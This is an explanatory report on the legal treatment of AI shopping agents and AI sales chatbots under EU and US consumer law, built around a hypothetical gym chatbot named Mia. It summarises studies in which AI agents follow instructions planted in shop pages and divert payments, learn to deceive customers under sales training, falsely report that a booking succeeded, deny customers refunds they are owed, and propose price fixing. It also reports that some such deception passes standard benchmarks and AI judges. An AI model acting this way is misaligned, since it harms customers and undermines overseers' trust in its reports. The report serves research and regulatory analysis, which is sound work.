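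- she confirms every contract that the agent proposes
- she confirms only some contracts, using criteria she sets herself, such as a maximum price
- the agent concludes contracts without asking her

The trader must confirm the consumer's choice on a durable medium, such as an email, and she can change it at any time. She must make the choice actively, so a company can't switch on full autonomy by default and leave her to find the setting.

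Whenever the agent asks for the consumer's consent, it must first give her the basic facts about the contract, including the price and the seller's identity. A fully autonomous agent never asks, so she may learn these facts only afterwards. But the proposal's preamble says that using an agent does not waive her other rights, so if her agent signed her up for something online, she would normally still have fourteen days to withdraw.

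Article 27 eases the information duties where software acts on both sides of a transaction, presumably because there is little point in laying out a page that no person will read. But Busch had suggested that agents may need more information than people, in machine-readable form, because long lists don't overwhelm software. If Article 27 only removed duties without requiring machine-readable information in their place, agents would have less to compare.

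### Double agents

The strictest rule is Article 26(4)(b). If anyone pays the agent's provider for suggesting a contract, or the provider has any conflict of interest involving the seller, the agent must tell the consumer and wait for her to confirm, whatever level of autonomy she chose. According to Dolejš, Busch sees this rule as a way to stop AI agents from becoming "double agents" and considers the rules on agents the most innovative part of the proposal. Busch isn't neutral, since the Commission's impact assessment draws on his work.

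Suppose a consumer lets her agent buy vitamins for under 50 euros without asking. If the agent's maker has no ties to the shop, the agent can place a 30-euro order. If the shop pays the maker a commission, the agent has to tell her and wait for an answer. Legal 500 points out that an agent funded by subscriptions could therefore act alone, while one funded by commissions would have to ask each time. That gives companies a reason to charge consumers instead of shops. It may also mean that people who can't afford a subscription get an agent that interrupts them more often.

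It is less clear how much the disclosure would help. In Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, more than half of the shoppers chose a sponsored book despite a warning and labels. Those shoppers could at least look at the other books, whereas a consumer whose agent proposes one gym and mentions a commission doesn't see the gyms the agent left out. Lawmakers could require the agent to show her the best offer it found from a seller that pays no commission, so she can see what the commission might be costing her.

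The words "any conflict of interest" also need limits. A shop always has an interest in what its own assistant sells, so on a literal reading the assistant could never buy anything without asking the consumer. The preamble seems to support this reading, because it mentions a merchant's product preferences as well as sponsored suggestions. The result would be sensible, but it would make the choice of full autonomy meaningless for shops' own assistants.

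Until the DFA applies, consumers must rely on older rules. Busch thinks existing duties to explain how a service ranks products probably extend to agents' recommendations, because their wording is technology-neutral. He is less sure whether the DSA's rules on recommender systems apply, since that depends on whether an agent counts as an online platform. Beyond disclosure, he would consider a duty of "loyalty by design", which would require providers to build agents that put the consumer first.

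### What sways a shopping agent

An agent with no paying partners can still buy badly. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues had leading AI models shop in a mock online store and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. All the models favoured the top row, but different models favoured different columns. They were less likely to choose a product with a "sponsored" tag and more likely to choose one that the platform endorsed. When a seller's AI made small changes to a product description to suit AI buyers, the product could gain a substantial share of sales.

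The result for sponsored tags suggests that advertising labels may protect agents better than they protect people. But it also gives marketplaces a reason to replace those labels with "recommended" badges, if that is legal.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. The customers' agents had a severe bias towards the first proposal they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. The researchers also let some businesses cheat, with tactics ranging from false credentials to planted instructions (commands hidden in text the agent reads). None of these tactics worked on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but with OpenAI's GPT-4o, planted instructions diverted every payment to the cheating business.

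Agents also differ in how well they bargain. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) set AI buyers against AI sellers and found that some models got significantly better deals for their users than others. Some overspent or accepted unreasonable offers. A consumer with a weaker agent may therefore pay more than her neighbour for the same thing without either of them knowing.

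All three experiments used simulated money and models that companies have since replaced. Newer models may resist planted instructions better. Sellers can adapt too, because a shop can test a page on the most popular agents thousands of times before publishing it, which it could not do with human customers. Busch, writing in July 2026, found that the research on whether AI models share human biases was inconclusive. He also warned of manipulation that would have no effect on a person, such as changes to a picture that humans can't see but that alter how an agent interprets it.

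### Protection for the person, but not for her agent

In his paper for CERRE, Busch mainly objects that EU law protects consumers from dark patterns but gives no equivalent protection to the agents acting for them. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) forbids practices that distort the average consumer's behaviour. An instruction for her agent in invisible text can't mislead the average consumer, because she never sees it.

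A court could still protect her. Most people would say that a seller who lies to a consumer's human broker has deceived the consumer, and a judge could treat a lie to her software the same way, because it affects what she buys and what she pays. The UCPD's general clause might also help, since planting commands in a shop page would be hard to defend as professional diligence. The US ban on deceptive practices raises much the same question, because the FTC asks what would mislead a reasonable consumer.

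This argument works best for false statements. It is much weaker when a seller says nothing false but exploits a known habit of the software, for example by always answering first. The average-consumer test gives a court no standard for that case, because the average consumer isn't in a hurry and nobody has told the courts what an average agent is like. In one respect the problem may be easier with agents than with people, because an authority could show a suspicious page to the ten most popular agents, with and without the suspicious element, and count how often each one bought.

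The DFA's ban on manipulative design doesn't obviously close the gap, since Article 10 also protects "consumers" and their economic behaviour. Legal 500 and Dolejš describe Article 26 as placing its duties on the agent's supplier, not on the shops the agent visits.

Busch has asked for more than this for some time. *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* (Tamim, 2025) reports that his 2025 paper called for agents that record the reasons for their decisions, let people override them and resist hijacking, and for standard software interfaces through which agents could buy, cancel and withdraw. In February 2026, in CERRE's *The Digital Fairness Act and the Future of EU Consumer Law* (2026), he still called agentic commerce the "blind spot" of the political debate. Nine months later the Commission met part of his request by proposing two articles on agentic commerce.

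In July Busch also proposed "compliance by protocol", which would write the consumer's rights into the shared technical standards behind agent purchases. Agents increasingly deal with shops through such standards, including the Universal Commerce Protocol, rather than through web pages. An order might go through only if it carried the required information and a valid sign of consent, and software could use an equivalent of the button for withdrawing from a contract. For agents that act alone, he suggests a circuit breaker, such as requiring a human to confirm again above a certain price. The DFA leaves that limit to the consumer, except where the agent's maker has a conflict of interest.

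CERRE's members include companies that build or deal with AI agents, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that gave the paper's series support or input. Some of these companies would benefit from legal certainty about automated contracts, which is a reason for some caution about Busch's warning that unclear law will keep agents out of Europe. Their interest matters less for the gap in the rules on manipulation, because anyone can check that against the wording of the directive.

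The main objection to legislating now is that nobody knows which standards or business models will win. Busch accepts this, and would wait before translating the rules on buttons into rules for protocols. But he thinks acting too late is now the greater risk, as it was with online platforms. The objection is weak against a plain ban on manipulating a consumer's agent, because such a ban wouldn't depend on any particular technology.

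Even with such a ban, somebody would have to bear the loss when an agent buys the wrong product or follows a planted instruction. According to Busch, EU consumer law gives little guidance on how to divide that loss between the consumer, the agent's provider and the shop.

### Must the agent identify itself to the shop?

A shop may also want to know whether it is dealing with a person. The leading dispute concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, whose assistant can shop for its users. Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products weren't authorised to use Amazon's store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Perplexity declined to use a "user-agent string" (a line of text identifying the software) that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

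Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It alleged that Perplexity's assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). A district court granted an injunction against Perplexity on 9 March 2026. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the injunction that month, as Bristows' *Spotlight on Agentic AI* notes, and vacated it on 4 August.

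The court based its decision on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the page. Only the browser on the user's computer contacts Amazon. The hacking law punishes whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court held that the user, not Perplexity, was the one accessing Amazon's computers. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes a passage that calls the assistant "a tool, not a person". The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser.

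In *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, Rijo (2026) reports that Perplexity compared its assistant to a browser that fills in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had described the assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. The court didn't choose between the two comparisons.

Perplexity did not win a right for agents to shop anonymously. The court said it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it left other claims open. In a footnote, it added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray warns that the result might differ for an agent that contacts a shop directly from its maker's servers.

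Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and lost on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later it filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details, though Meta had said Muse can't see passwords. No court appears to have ruled on the new complaint against Perplexity by early December.

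An American shop can require agents to identify themselves in its terms, but no general federal law requires it. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, introduced in the House in July, would change that. MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* describes it as a measure against AI crawlers that collect web content. But according to TollBit, which sells websites tools for dealing with AI bots, the text also covers a bot that "otherwise interacts with" a website without disclosing its identity and purpose. That could include a shopping agent.

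In the EU, Article 50(1) does not require an agent to identify itself to a web page, because the Article protects people, not shops' software.

Identification can leave the consumer worse off, because a shop that recognises her agent can block it, show it different prices or give it a page designed to exploit its habits. Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalisation on its pages, though some consumers would see that as an advantage. But shops have good reasons to guard against fraud and stolen passwords, and they need to know that a visitor is an agent before they can send it machine-readable information. A duty to identify would be fairer if the law also banned shops from treating agents worse without good reason.

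Relying on contract terms puts the risk on the customer. In a notice to people using Muse, Amazon said that an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Commenting on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where users stand if Perplexity is not liable, since Amazon might bring claims against them instead. A shop is unlikely to sue its own customers over a small purchase, but it could close their accounts.

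The AI AGENT Act, a draft bill from the Democratic senator Mark Warner, would require large platforms to admit authorised agents "on the same terms as a user" (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Only agents registered with the FTC could use that access, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). They would have to protect users' data, keep real-time records and avoid acting against their users' interests (PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents*).

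Warner's bill would arguably forbid a paid agent from promoting a worse deal, whereas Article 26 allows it as long as the agent discloses the payment and the consumer agrees. The bill may be harder to enforce, because the FTC would have to work out which deal was best for a particular user. Warner's 2019 attempt to open up large platforms failed.

### An agent bargains with Mia

Suppose a woman in the EU asks her agent to find a twelve-month gym membership near her office for at most 35 euros a month, and lets it sign without asking her. The agent opens a web chat with Mia, a gym's chatbot. Mia starts at 40 euros but can offer 25% off, which would bring the price down to 30. The woman's agent mentions its limit of 35 euros. Mia offers exactly 35 and falsely claims that the offer ends at midnight. The woman's agent accepts within a second, and the gym pays the agent's maker 20 euros for the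 new member.

| Step | If she were chatting herself | With her agent in between |
|---|---|---|
| Mia doesn't say that it is an AI | Breach of Article 50(1) | No duty if nobody intends the output to reach a person |
| Mia invents a deadline | Blacklisted practice | Disputed, because no consumer reads the claim |
| The chain's page contains a command that only software can read | No effect on her | No specific rule; perhaps the general clause |
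| Mia uses the limit of 35 euros | Ordinary bargaining | No specific consumer rule |
| The agent accepts the contract | She must explicitly acknowledge that she has to pay | Unclear whether the agent can do this for her |
| The gym pays the agent's maker | No agent to pay | General rules on hidden advertising today; disclosure and her confirmation under Article 26 |

Her agent's slip in revealing her limit costs the consumer 5 euros a month, or 60 euros over the year. It would be odd to forbid Mia to use a figure that the agent volunteered, since any human salesperson would use it too. The consumer's complaint is better directed at the agent's maker, which sold her a poor negotiator. She would have a much stronger case against the chain if Mia had used a planted command to extract the figure.

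The false deadline is harder to classify. The blacklist forbids it because it rushes consumers and leaves them too little time for an informed choice. The chain could argue that software that decides within a second needs no more time. That argument fails if the agent would otherwise have kept comparing gyms until the morning, which it might be possible to check in the agent's log.

Under the DFA, the 20-euro payment would return the decision to her. Her agent would have to disclose the payment, name the gym and the price, and wait for her to confirm. She would probably agree, since 35 euros is within her limit. The disclosure would not have to include the fact that Mia would have accepted 30.

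## Who is responsible when an agent manipulates without being told to?

Nobody at the gym chain told Mia to invent deadlines, but the chain trained it with a score that rewarded sales and retention. Experiments suggest that such training can teach a model to deceive, and that some models deceive customers even without it. Under most consumer law the business is responsible anyway, because liability depends on how a message affects customers, not on what anybody intended. California's bot law requires intent, so it is nearly useless against a tactic nobody planned.

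### How a sales agent learns to mislead

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell electronics. Twenty customers simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini chose between two pitches for each product, and the researchers trained each model on the pitch most customers preferred. In a second version of the training, the models also learned to predict what the customers thought of each pitch.

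The abstract reports a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing alongside a 6.3% increase in sales. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different versions of the training. The 14.0% is a relative increase. Misleading pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60% of the total, or about one more in every 300. Qwen's rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43% in the first version of the training, although its sales hardly improved.

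The experiment is therefore better evidence that sales training can increase deception than of the size of the increase. Deception increased even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description gave no material. Real people preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 56% of comparisons, so its advantage wasn't limited to simulated customers.

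In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues rewarded a model for approval from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a trip and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave bad feedback when they heard about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model stopped lying but started talking users out of the trip.

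Another result is more worrying for Mia's members. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from clues about their character. It encouraged them in habits such as drug use and gave everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not change. AI models simulated the users' reactions, so the experiment doesn't show how often real customers would reward such behaviour. But Mia has a file on each member, which gives it better clues than that model had.

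*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known measurement of manipulation by models without extra training. It gave 14 models 660 prompts meant to provoke six kinds of bad behaviour, such as flattery and pretending to be a friend. The models showed these behaviours in 48% of cases on average, from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The results are now mainly of historical interest, because companies have since replaced these models. Customers also rarely write prompts designed to provoke such behaviour.

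### Newer models under commercial pressure

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 newer models as customer-service agents. The employer stood to gain if the agent denied customers a refund, a cancellation or something else the rules entitled them to. The instructions gave the agent a business goal but never told it to lie. Each model first answered a neutral question about what the customer was entitled to, and the researchers counted a lie only if that answer was correct.

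Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost never lied. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in slightly more than half of the cases, and the average across all 18 models was about a quarter. The customers were simulated. Suspicious customers caught 72% of the lies told by the 11 models that lied often, while trusting customers caught 32%. A member who has exchanged friendly texts with Mia for fourteen months is probably closer to the trusting customers.

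*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai et al., 2026) found more widespread exaggeration when agents competed. Seller agents wrote descriptions of real data tools, with the sole instruction to get their tool selected more often. Agents running on all five commercial models tested began claiming features that their tools mostly failed to deliver. On one marketplace, descriptions by Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash ended up with an average of 4.7 claims that contradicted the seller's own evidence, while the other models averaged at most 0.8. The buyers were also AI agents, and their success rate in getting the data they wanted fell from 89% to about 30% when Gemini was the seller.

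A business can therefore reduce the risk considerably by choosing its model carefully. But the models in both experiments had no sales training, whereas the chain trained Mia on sales, so a model that passes such a test may behave worse after sales training.

### Which laws ask about intent

| Law | State of mind required | Does it reach a false deadline that nobody planned? |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | Intent to mislead about the bot's identity, in order to deceive knowingly | Probably not |
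| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | None if the effect is there | Yes, but only if the harm is significant |
| UCPD | None for false statements; knowledge of a customer's misfortune can make selling aggressive | Yes |
| Section 5 | None | Yes, if a case is in the public interest |
| US law on online subscriptions (ROSCA) | None for a violation; actual or implied knowledge for civil penalties | Yes, if the deadline helped to sell a new membership online |
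| Washington's companion law | None, but the operator need only take reasonable measures | No, though it could reach an unplanned guilt appeal to a minor |

The California Legislature wrote its bot law for people who set up bots to deceive others. Nobody did that in Mia's case, because the deadlines came from training, and each employee can truthfully say she never meant to deceive anyone. The law also gives the chain a reason not to read Mia's conversations, since a manager who discovers the deadlines and leaves them in place would be much easier to convict of knowing deception.

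A court could instead look for intent in the software, but it might find little. In the simulation described in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026), 13 models ran competing vending-machine businesses for a year, with no instructions to be honest or dishonest. Of the 2,583 emails the agents sent each other, 12.6% contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to fix prices. The researchers had a record of the agent's reasoning for 218 of these emails, and an AI judge found a bad intention in the reasoning for only 33, mostly proposals to fix prices. It found none in the reasoning for the 131 emails with false factual claims. Two other AI judges, which classified the emails slightly differently, found four and five such cases.

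The records were summaries, so they may have left out some bad intentions. The agents' behaviour was also ambiguous. They could have checked every false claim about a payment against their own bank ledger, and in 73% of those cases they had read the ledger within the previous simulated day. Li and colleagues could not establish whether the false claims were lies or mistakes, though the difference would not matter to the recipient.

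Reasoning records can also make bad behaviour look innocent. In the experiment on user feedback, Williams and colleagues found that the model almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. If Mia's log read "a deadline will help her commit to her health", that would not prove whether Mia meant to help or to deceive.

It is still reasonable to consider intent, because language models make mistakes that no company can entirely prevent, and a large penalty for a single one would be unfair. But a law can treat the false statement as a violation and consider intent when setting the penalty. ROSCA does roughly this, because the FTC can seek civil penalties only from a company that knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that it was breaking the rules. Under the AI Act, authorities consider whether a violation was intentional or negligent when they set the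 fine. With this approach, the chain would have to put right the first false deadline, and would risk a serious penalty if it left Mia running after complaints revealed a pattern.

### Whose words are they?

A business may accept that a statement was false but deny that it made the statement. Air Canada made a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. A man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could claim the discount after travelling, although another page on the airline's website said he couldn't. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument and awarded the man about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

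The tribunal also saw no reason why the customer should have checked the chatbot's answer against another page. By that reasoning, the chain couldn't rely much on a correct price list elsewhere on its site. The decision doesn't bind other courts, though. The tribunal found the airline negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so a company with good evidence of testing might have done better.

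Utah's statute does not let a business defend itself by blaming its AI agent when the state enforces its consumer protection laws. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority reaches much the same result by treating an agent like an employee.

California has a broader rule for civil lawsuits, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule, known as AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. A company may still dispute that the AI caused the harm, or argue that nobody could have foreseen it. The second argument is getting harder to make about sales agents, because the experiments on sales training gave companies reason to expect false claims from an agent rewarded only for sales.

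However, AB 316 doesn't remove the requirement in California's bot law that the plaintiff prove knowing deception. The chain can still argue that no employee knew about the deadlines, because that argument challenges the plaintiff's proof of knowledge rather than blaming the software.

### Dividing responsibility between companies

Up to three companies may have shaped what a customer reads: the model's maker, the company that built the agent and the business that uses it. The customer usually knows only the business using the agent, and that business also gains from the sale, so it makes sense that consumer law lets her hold it responsible without first finding out whose engineering failed.

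The companies should divide the cost according to who could most easily have prevented the problem. If a model invents policies as soon as it has a sales target, its maker could have found this by testing the model as a seller. Tang and colleagues recommend such tests before deployment. If nothing checks the agent's offers against the real price list, the agent's builder is at fault. If a score rewards retention but doesn't count complaints, whoever chose the score is at fault. The gym chain would bear most of the responsibility because it built and trained Mia, and the model's maker never saw the score or the members' files.

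A gym that rents a finished agent has a better claim against its vendor. The vendor may serve 200 gyms, so it can notice a tactic that appears only twice at each. But whether the gym recovers its losses will depend largely on its contract, and software contracts often exclude or cap such claims.

The law only partly follows this division. The AI Act's ban on manipulation covers an agent's provider and deployer, but the maker of a general-purpose model does not automatically count as either. The UCPD mainly applies to the trader who deals with the customer. AB 316 covers developers as well as users, and PolicyRisk's *California AB 316* notes that the parties may present evidence that other people or companies were at fault. The FTC can also pursue a supplier that gives others the means to deceive. It used that theory against the writing tool Rytr but later set its order aside.

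The EU's new Product Liability Directive adds little for customers who have only lost money. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. The manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it wasn't at fault, and in some cases so is the maker of a defective component, which could be a language model. But the directive compensates only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. The member who paid 90 euros because of a false deadline would get nothing under the directive, and neither would the woman in debt who signed a 4,560-euro contract, unless the experience made her ill. The directive matters more for companion chatbots, which can harm users' mental health.

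For financial losses, EU customers must rely on consumer law. Since 2022 the UCPD has required member states to offer remedies to people harmed by unfair practices, including compensation and, where appropriate, a lower price or cancellation of the contract. Few people would sue over 90 euros, but consumer organisations can bring a joint action for thousands of members. They would have to prove a pattern. The European Commission has withdrawn a proposal that would have made it easier to prove a company's fault in AI cases.

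### Proving a pattern

Suppose an inspector joins the gym and asks Mia to cancel. If Mia invents a deadline in a share *p* of such conversations, the chance of missing it in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it happens in a third of cancellations, eight attempts give a 96% chance of seeing it at least once. If it happens in 1% of them, the inspector needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance. The inspector must also check after midnight each time whether the discount has ended.

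Ordinary test customers, however many there were, would not encounter the tactic if Mia used it only on members in trouble. A test member would need a history of missed payments and late-night messages, which takes months to build, so the chain's own records are usually better evidence.

Besides the transcripts, an authority needs the list of offers that Mia was allowed to make that day, which shows whether the deadline was false. To prove that Mia exploited a member's debts, the authority needs to know which parts of the member's file the model was given when it wrote the message. The chain should also keep the model version, the instructions, the training score and the results of any experiments with different sales tactics.

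The law does not clearly require most of this. The AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems, and selling gym memberships is not a high-risk use. In the United States, the FTC's telemarketing rule requires sellers to keep each substantially different sales script for five years. Keeping them was simple when a call centre used six scripts, but Mia writes a new one for almost every call. EU data protection law also pushes companies to delete personal data they no longer need, and these conversations contain diagnoses and family troubles. The chain could keep full transcripts for a limited period, such as two years, and bar its sales staff from reading them.

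Under EU data protection law, a member can obtain a copy of her own conversations but not anyone else's, so she can't tell whether 3,000 other people were given the same "last chance". EU consumer authorities can demand a company's records and make test purchases under a false identity, and American plaintiffs can demand relevant records once a lawsuit is under way. An authority could protect members' privacy by first asking for totals and then checking a sample of the conversations.

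Deleting the records might not help the chain much. Under the UCPD, an authority or court can require a trader to prove a factual claim and can treat the claim as false if the trader can't. Without a record of its offers, the chain would struggle to show that any of Mia's deadlines was real.

### What the gym chain should do

Telling Mia to be honest is not enough. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI merchants in a simulated marketplace had fabrication rates of 63% to 80% when they faced competition, even though they had been told to be truthful. The merchants fabricated far less when false claims reduced their reputation and sales and a short note prompted them to reconsider after a loss. This suggests that the chain should first change how it scores Mia's conversations. A conversation could lose points if the member later complains,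 asks for a refund or keeps paying without ever visiting.

The false deadlines have a simpler fix. Mia should be able to state an expiry time only if it comes from the chain's offer system, and ordinary code should check each message before the member sees it. Tannenbaum used such a filter for prices, discounts and policies in his trial on 100 websites. He also trained his sales agent on examples of offers and claims it must not make. A version trained without those examples scored slightly higher on a sales benchmark (7.13 versus 7.01 out of 10) but lower on a test of following shop policies (58% versus 73%). If those results carry over to Mia, training it to follow the rules would reduce the chain's sales very little.

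The chain should test the exact version of the model it uses, and test again after every update. In the vending-machine simulation, results varied far more between versions of one company's models than between company averages, so a good result for last year's model is weak evidence about this year's.

Regular audits should oversample members who mention debt, illness or loneliness. Tannenbaum's auditors read 2,000 of his agent's conversations and found false urgency and similar tactics in 0.01% of its messages, probably only one or two. The result is good, but the company has an interest in it, and a random sample of that size would include only about 40 conversations with a group that makes up 2% of customers. AI judges can read every conversation, but in experiments by Williams and colleagues they often missed the subtler manipulation. The chain should also compare how often vulnerable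 and other members give up trying to cancel.

Finally, the chain needs a rule for when to switch Mia off. In Tannenbaum's trial, an agent had to stop on a website if complaints exceeded three times their usual rate, or if more than 0.1% of conversations contained an unauthorised offer. Unauthorised discounts triggered pauses on two sites. A gym could do the same and let members cancel through a plain web form while Mia is offline.

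These precautions would help the chain most where the legal outcome depends on whether it took reasonable care, for example in a negligence claim or when an authority sets a fine. They would also help it argue under the AI Act that a rare false deadline was incidental, but they would not make the deadline lawful under the UCPD. If the agent still sends a false deadline, the chain should offer the discount to every member who received it, and let those who stayed because of it leave with a refund.
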